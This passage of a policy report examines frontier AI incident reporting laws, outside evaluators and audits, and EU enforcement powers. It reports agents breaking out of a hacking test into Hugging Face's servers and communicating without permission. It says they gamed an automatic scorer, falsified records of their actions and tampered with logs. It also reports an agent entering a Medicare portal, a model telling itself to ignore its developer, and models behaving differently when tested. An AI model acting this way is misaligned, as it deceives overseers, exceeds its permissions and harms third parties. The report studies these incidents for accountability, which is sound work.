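The EU's definition is broader in this respect. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The patient's death could therefore count if the model contributed to it. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027.

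The state laws also don't require deployers to report incidents. California's law, which CounselStack reproduces, lets any member of the public report an incident but requires only developers to do so. It exempts the reports from the state's public records act. New York's reports are also confidential, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

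None of the five duties automatically leads to an independent investigation. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to other parts of government. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) explains that, to measure this ability accurately, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The agents had reached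 a limited amount of private data.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first three kinds of incident clearly did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

The fourth is less clear. KQED attributes the gap to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Outside investigators later found that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. But the falsifications were small trials, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that they rarely seemed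 motivated to deceive humans. An official would also have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's answer is defensible, but it came 16 days before the investigators published this evidence. A developer is normally the first to judge whether an incident meets the threshold, and it may be the only party with the facts needed to check that judgement.

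OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, though it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Under European Commission guidance, which is not binding, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident.

### METR's investigation

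OpenAI also invited METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, to examine what the agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR's 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They found that about 1,200 of the agents under investigation had communicated without permission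 and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

OpenAI first said the breach occurred because the models were looking for the answers to their test, which Hugging Face might have held. Wijk and colleagues investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to trick the scorer.

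However, OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. It limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended, or how well the company had investigated and responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remained an open question.

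METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators said that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also wrote that they worried that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice, to answer their questions and to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

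The result is good evidence about how the agents behaved but very little about how the company did. In Bovens's terms, the actor chose which questions the forum could ask. Members of Congress, another forum, also had little success when they demanded key records from OpenAI, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general has announced an investigation.

### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government portal in June. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached public and non-public files on a statistics site for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)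 calls it a "research model", so this too was apparently internal use. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody was believed at that stage to have lost personal information.

Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, 84 days later, on 10 September. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI had by then known about the breach for a month, and that it sent the news to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages, also describes delays and worries in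 Canberra.

A 72-hour deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach about a month before it told the agency, the breach had already gone undetected for nearly eight weeks. The three state deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to discover the breach sooner.

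The state definitions probably would not have covered this breach either. Fischer and Presta say no such case has clearly met them so far. Even if one did, the laws require reports to state agencies but impose no general duty to warn the organisation that the agent broke into. That organisation may need the information most urgently, since it can change passwords, check its records and tell the people affected.

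### OpenAI's voluntary framework

Outsiders have sometimes disclosed incidents before the developer did. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fall into either category.

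OpenAI published its own procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment (unintended behaviour by a model), and the safety and alignment teams review it. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. OpenAI has announced no equivalent target for larger investigations, which take longer.

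This last track is for complex cases that generally involve third parties. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would probably both have fallen under it, so the targets would not have applied to the two incidents that prompted the most concern. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but that security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details.

OpenAI also decides which incidents to make public, since its framework is voluntary and leaves it free to conceal cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal only internally, to senior leadership. California and Illinois protect certain employees who take serious concerns to the authorities, but according to Morrison Foerster, New York's law does not.

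The framework goes further than the state laws in one respect, because OpenAI publishes accounts of individual events, including some that harmed nobody. One of the first six accounts describes an unreleased model that wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developer's messages, of which OpenAI found 27. At least three of the six cases arose in training, and the oldest dated from October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

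When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that publishes six incidents may also seem less safe than one that publishes none, even if the second has had more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. A legal duty to report would reduce the more open company's disadvantage by applying to its competitors as well.

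### GovAI's seven recommendations

Two days after OpenAI published its framework, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* set out seven changes to the American and European rules. GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
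3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell which agent took an action;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, which are legal protections, for candid and early reports;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and have them share the lessons across the industry.

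The first recommendation would make the largest difference in the United States. State reporting forms already include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the main gap there is how much harm triggers a report. A breach that exposed only limited data might count as a near miss if the same behaviour could have done much more damage elsewhere.

Better attribution would help shorten the time a victim takes to find out who is attacking it, which reporting deadlines cannot do. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but did not know who. If agents carried a reliable identifier, the victim could contact the developer at once. Attribution will not work if an agent can remove or forge its identifier, so the developer would also need its own record of which systems its agents contacted.

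That record has to be preserved. Wijk and colleagues say that their data missed a small fraction of the activity related to the attack and that agents had tried to tamper with some logs. Developers could keep a copy that the agents cannot change, and the law could set how long they must keep it. Without such a rule, a company might innocently delete the evidence months before anyone connected it to a breach.

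An independent investigation would fix the main limitation of METR's work if someone other than the developer set its scope. It could then cover the events in May and the developer's response to them. GovAI's proposal allows for different kinds of investigator, from an outside evaluator to a permanent public board.

### Objections to wider reporting

A broader duty could flood agencies with trivial reports, particularly of near misses. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to collect a report of every security failure at an AI company. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face breach. If 1% of 30,000 agents each took an unauthorized action, one round of tests would produce 300 reports.

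Lawmakers could avoid this by basing reporting rules on how far an incident reaches. An agent that enters another organisation's systems would trigger a prompt report, whatever damage it did. A failed attempt that never left the developer's network would go into a periodic count, with more detail for the worst cases. New York and Illinois already require large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the agencies will have a way to receive these counts. The industry's position is compatible with this approach. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notice of "actionable information to the right sets of actors".

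The present threshold is a political compromise. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach, though he also told KQED that SB 53 is strong. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 strengthened.

Publishing the details of an incident could reveal a flaw that other companies have not repaired, or show attackers which methods work. That is a good reason to delay publication, but not to withhold a report from the authorities or the victim. The state laws go beyond delay by keeping individual reports confidential and letting the public see only anonymised summaries. California's first summary could be empty if no incident meets the state's threshold, even though agents broke into several organisations that year. A fuller account, without the technical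 steps, could follow once the companies had repaired the flaws.

Developers also worry that a report will become evidence against them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from an AI policy think tank, suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Some legal risks are smaller than they may seem. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional access, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI system acting by itself. But a company might still face lawsuits or an attorney general's investigation, and its lawyers would probably advise it to say little.

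A narrow safe harbour could stop courts from using an incident report as evidence while leaving them free to use the underlying logs. Immunity for the incident itself would be too generous, because the victim could lose compensation in exchange for a report that mostly helps the industry. Regulators could also reduce penalties for developers that report quickly, and withdraw the protection from those that hide relevant facts. Such a rule would have given OpenAI a reason to tell Australia in August instead of waiting for its investigation to finish.

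The remaining objection is that developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour in order to measure it, so a duty to report every instance could punish the companies that test most thoroughly. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development of models before release, and New York exempts universities engaged in academic research. The objection justifies exempting behaviour that stays inside a test, but not a break-in at another company, which never agreed to the experiment and suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale.

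## Can outside evaluators hold developers to account?

METR could study the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI invited it in, and OpenAI decided which events it could examine. Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer in similar ways. They include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, university groups, government institutes and commercial testing firms. The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire external auditors. Outside evaluators regularly find problems, but it is much harder to establish whether developers act on them.

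### What outside evaluators do

OpenAI lists three kinds of work that outsiders do on its models. Some run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is meant to serve. Some review the methods OpenAI uses to measure and interpret risk. Specialists try a model on real tasks from their field and tell OpenAI how capable it seems.

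Developers still do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' reports, which means that much of the industry relies on them.

Developers describe a limited role for outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that third-party assessments can confirm a developer's results, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. But it recommends them only "where appropriate", and lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that such evaluations provide "additional evidence" for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator in this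 position is more like a consultant than an inspector, because the developer decides what to do if the evidence contradicts its claims.

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* points out that people use the word "auditing" both for producing evidence, for example by trying to break into a developer's servers, and for weighing all the evidence to decide how dangerous a model is. These jobs take different skills. According to the essay, outsiders will probably produce only a small part of the relevant facts, and companies will report the rest. If so, whoever weighs the evidence will mostly be working from the company's own account and will need some way to check it.

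### What evaluators need to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the replies, and sometimes the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This is enough to show that a model gives dangerous help. If the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, evaluators can also estimate how much help the model would give if its safeguards failed. But black-box tests are weak evidence that a model can't do something, because the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way or not often enough.

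Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each word of a reply. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of that exact reply. An evaluator can therefore learn that a model would write a particular set of harmful instructions about once in a million tries, without running it a million times. The true risk is higher, since the model could give the same instructions in other words.

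With white-box access, evaluators can examine all of the model's internal calculations and train it further. They can fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals and see what a thief might get from stolen weights. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need such access because some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave more safely when tested. A model's replies could look the same whether it is safe or has only recognised the test. Its internals might show the difference, although methods for interpreting them are imperfect.

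Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Minor updates; models with low systemic risk | Abilities that the queries failed to bring out |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | Large jumps in capability | What the model could do after further training |
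| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Step changes in capability; launches that depend on the results | How people will use the model, and how the company will run it |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues intend their access levels to fill this gap. They match AL1 to what the code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes.

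Time can matter as much as access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week may be enough for a fixed list of questions, but OpenAI acknowledges in its playbook that the old practice was to test models as if they were chatbots. Many models now work as agents, and a single task can take hours. An evaluator who finds a fault in the set-up midweek may have to start again with two days left. For evaluators who get no access before release, the public version's filters can hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

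Developers have some good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. A model's output probabilities can reveal its approximate size and design, and evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass secrets between them. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and software that lets evaluators study a model's internals without downloading the weights. But company staff have to set this up, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

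Information about the model includes its training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. Only staff can answer some questions, such as which tests the company dropped and which results worried people. This kind of access is still rare. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that even OpenAI's new "embedded assessors" cannot read the company's internal Slack messages.

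### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale, separate from evaluators' level of access, for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The audits they propose would cover the whole company, including its security, decision-making and internal use of models. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened during an internal test, so an audit of only OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

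Suppose a developer claims that its filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. Here is roughly what an auditor could establish at each level.

- **AAL-1.** The auditor tests the filters on a system that the developer provides and reports how many requests get through. This can show that the filters work on that system, but not that every customer's requests pass through the same filters.
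- **AAL-2.** The auditor also sees internal records, talks to staff and relies less on the company's statements. It might discover that engineers had switched the filters off for some customers. It could not exclude the possibility that someone had falsified the records.
- **AAL-3.** The auditor takes still less on trust and examines more of the company's systems and processes. A careful deception might still succeed.
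- **AAL-4.** The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to affect the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. So for now, any outsiders who give assurances about a frontier model have to assume that the developer has not seriously misled them.

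Even an AAL-4 audit would not settle whether blocking 99% of such requests is good enough. Someone would still have to set a standard.

Audit conclusions also go out of date. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that, for much of the year, a yearly audit would have described a version users no longer had. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically do a thorough review of slow-moving matters such as governance, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor for changes in between.

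### What happens after an adverse finding

The best evidence on whether developers act on outsiders' findings is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. It covers 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, taken from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

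The researchers classified 211 findings, a minority, as adverse, meaning that they were empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard. They used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. This makes it hard for a company to object that the standard came from outside, but it probably excludes many harms of everyday use, such as sycophancy, because the frameworks mostly don't cover them.

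Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

A company counts as having responded only if it described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Suppose an evaluator shows that a certain trick gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the company's next system card mentions "improved robustness to misuse". That would not count, even if the evaluator's work led directly to the improvement.

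We therefore can't tell from the study how many problems remain unfixed. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it because it doesn't want to advertise the flaw, its lawyers object, or it had already found the problem itself. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true share with a fix would be 102 of 179, or 57%, and the published record would look the same. It could also overstate the number of fixes, since a company can announce a measure that doesn't work.

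Published reports are also a selective sample of outsiders' work. If an evaluator warns a developer privately and the developer fixes the problem before launch, the finding and the fix may both go unpublished. Confidentiality agreements can keep unresolved problems out of the record too. The study's first-listed author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the access taxonomy and contributed to the proposal for frontier audits, so these three works are not independent.

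None of this makes the companies accountable in Bovens's sense, because they explain nothing when they fix a problem silently. A hospital that has read an adverse finding about the model behind its chatbot needs to know whether the developer has dealt with it, but there is usually no public answer.

The researchers documented some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

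Some have concluded that evaluators need formal mechanisms for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those in sectors such as food, drugs and finance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how this could work. The company would document and justify its response to each problem. The evaluator would then retest the system and check that the repair had not broken something else. The full report would go to both the company and an oversight body, so someone outside the company would know about a fix even if it stayed confidential.

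### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. California and New York do not require them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are those that exceed the law's threshold for training compute and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later gets a 90-day grace period.

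The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out its safety framework, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

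The law improves on voluntary arrangements in at least one respect, by entitling the auditor to all the materials it needs. But DLA Piper reads the law as requiring the developer to send officials only a redacted version of the report, and finds no explicit right for any state body to see the rest. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so a court might be able to obtain a copy.

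Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations", while Cooley (2026) expects AI audits to involve judgements about whether safeguards work. DLA Piper, quoting the law, describes an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, a narrower reading under which an auditor might never need to test a model.

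Developers write their own safety frameworks, so an audit that checks only whether a company followed its framework can pass a dangerous model. Suppose a company promises to ask each new model 500 questions about biological weapons and to add safeguards if the model gets more than half right. A new model gets 45% right, and the company releases it without the safeguards. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed the rule. The company passes, even if a model that scores 45% is already quite capable of helping someone make a weapon. Another company with a harmless model could fail because it skipped a review that its framework required.

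The law requires frameworks to address topics such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights, but companies still choose the thresholds. SaferAI's low grades for existing frameworks suggest that a company could comply fully and still promise very little. Audits might even encourage vagueness, since an auditor can show that a company broke a precise promise much more easily than that it broke a promise to "consider" a pause.

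The audits will also cover only catastrophic risks. The missing crisis line number, the sycophantic update and the bad advice on ibuprofen all fall outside the law's definition of these. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover unintended behaviour and social effects too, including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

Checking compliance is still worthwhile because an auditor of internal controls can investigate some of the most serious complaints about developers, including that executives overrode internal warnings or that safety teams had no authority. But companies may try to limit what they put in writing. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court.

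### Who pays and who grants access

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside organisations that help to evaluate them. The rest of the disclosed funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. An evaluator funded by philanthropy does not depend on the developer for income, but a field with so few funders can come to share their priorities. The paper could not map undisclosed funding.

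A developer can influence evaluators even if they refuse its money. It can decline to invite them back if it dislikes their report, and METR's investigators admitted that this worry had affected their drafting. It can also control publication. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators who tested GPT-5 before release were under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, while those who tested the public version could publish without it. OpenAI could therefore hold back the findings most relevant to the launch decision, although METR did publish a full report.

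METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). However, METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. The same paper considers "exit clauses", which let a developer withdraw from publication. These might persuade more companies to take part, but would also let a company suppress the reports the public most needs.

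Personal ties between evaluators and developers are harder to regulate. According to TIME, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years as a researcher there, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. Researchers who have worked at a frontier developer know how models are built and where problems are likely to be, and few people elsewhere have that experience.

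These ties led to a political dispute in September 2026, when companies were looking for evaluators that the White House would accept. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for this closeness and for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about catastrophic AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

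METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

The reply responds to the suggestion that an investigator was examining a company while her husband sat on the board of its foundation. Nothing in Curi's report indicates that the marriage influenced the findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI. But readers have to take this on trust, because AI evaluators have no common rule about which relationships they must disclose or when they should replace someone because of one. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Cooling-off periods would be burdensome in such a small field,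 but disclosure takes little effort and would at least let METR and its critics argue over the same facts.

### How financial auditing copes

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their financial statements. This arrangement has failed badly at times, most famously at the energy company Enron, which also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress let companies continue to pay their auditors but restricted the other services that auditors could sell them. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms.

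Letting a company pay its own auditor is tolerable if other things constrain the auditor. Accountants work to detailed standards that their clients did not write. Listed companies can't avoid an audit by refusing access, and an accounting firm that approves false figures may face investor lawsuits and PCAOB sanctions. AI evaluators face almost none of these constraints yet. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring, but the developer still chooses and hires its auditor.

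The lack of agreed standards is probably the hardest problem for outside evaluators. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI evaluators largely lack the kind of standards accountants have. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the third-party audits in a blueprint for federal rules relied on methods that do not yet exist. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. These gaps are real, though Booz Allen sells evaluations and benefits from pointing them out. Without agreed methods, an auditor has little basis for defending a finding that a client disputes.

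Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group, would eventually have the government assign a verifier for each type of risk, so that a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. However, the auditor would then depend on the government instead, and the September dispute suggests that officials prefer some evaluators to others.

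A clean financial audit means that a company's accounts are fair, but it doesn't prove that the company is a good investment. Readers of Illinois's first audit reports should be similarly careful about treating a clean one as proof that a model is safe.

### The burden of proof

Some critics think outside evaluation does more harm than good. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by Gabriel Alfour, gives three reasons: the plan for reducing risk through evaluations doesn't work, evaluators are not independent, and evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies.

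An American drug maker needs evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, but an AI developer can give outsiders a week with a new model and launch it unless they find something alarming. The outsiders then have to demonstrate danger, with less information and time than the developer has. If they run 10,000 tests and see no failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which would mean hundreds of thousands of failures a day on a service with a billion daily conversations. Yet the developer can truthfully announce that independent experts tested the model and found no problem.

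Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises another part of Alfour's case, that even a perfectly reliable warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation would yet halt a model because of an evaluation. The Belfer Center's count of one binding action in 211 adverse findings gives this considerable support. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) write that companies use evaluations as marketing and in arguments about regulation, while also offering them as a form of governance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* is less hostile to outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

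Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts that evaluations have many faults but argues that ignoring them is as much a mistake as trusting them. Building on this point, the best reply to Alfour is that the burden of proof depends on what happens when evidence is missing or unclear, which tests don't decide. Drug trials, which are also evaluations, put the burden on the manufacturer because the law forbids the sale until the results are good enough. A government that wanted the same rule for AI would need tests that could count as proof, people able to run them and some way to catch a developer that cheated. Abolishing outside evaluation would make such a rule harder to introduce and leave developers' claims unchallenged in the meantime.

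Evaluations can also create pressure for stronger rules. NPR reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI. Without outside access, the public would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of this use.

Alfour is largely right about how developers can use evaluations today, but the rules governing evaluations are at fault. Until those rules change, evaluators can make their results harder to misuse by stating how long they had for testing, what they could not see and how high a failure rate their tests could have missed. A developer would find it awkward to advertise a week of black-box queries as proof of safety if the evaluator had written in its summary that the model might still fail hundreds of thousands of times a day.

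## What can governments test and enforce today?

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or a company's internal records. A government can pass a law that gives its officials access without that permission, as the European Union has done. Governments can also test models themselves, set standards for tests that others run, or compel a company to change or withdraw a model. A government body that does one of these jobs well may have no power to do the others.

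| Body | Tests models | Sets standards for others' tests | Compels changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, and can demand access | Yes, mainly through a voluntary code of practice | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, if the developer agrees | Publishes methods that nobody has to follow | No |
| US federal testing centre (CAISSI) | Yes, if the developer agrees | Publishes voluntary guidance | No |
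| California, New York and Illinois | No | Require safety frameworks, but companies choose the tests and thresholds | Can fine, but not recall a model |

### The European Commission's powers

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists the powers it has had since 2 August 2026:

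- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have others do so, and demand the access this requires.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

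The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Any company below that could face a fine of up to €15 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face up to €600 million.

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers cover every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. The Commission can also fine companies for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. METR had to accept OpenAI's limits on what it could investigate at Hugging Face, but a developer that set such limits for the Commission would risk a fine.

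Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can then make them binding. A serious case may therefore lead first to negotiated commitments. These could fix the problem sooner than a contested order would, but outsiders may find it hard to tell how much the Commission gave up.

The Commission unit that would use the new powers had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It has since sent formal requests to more than 30 companies, or about one company per staff member. Other bodies can help, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September.

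### The first enforcement steps

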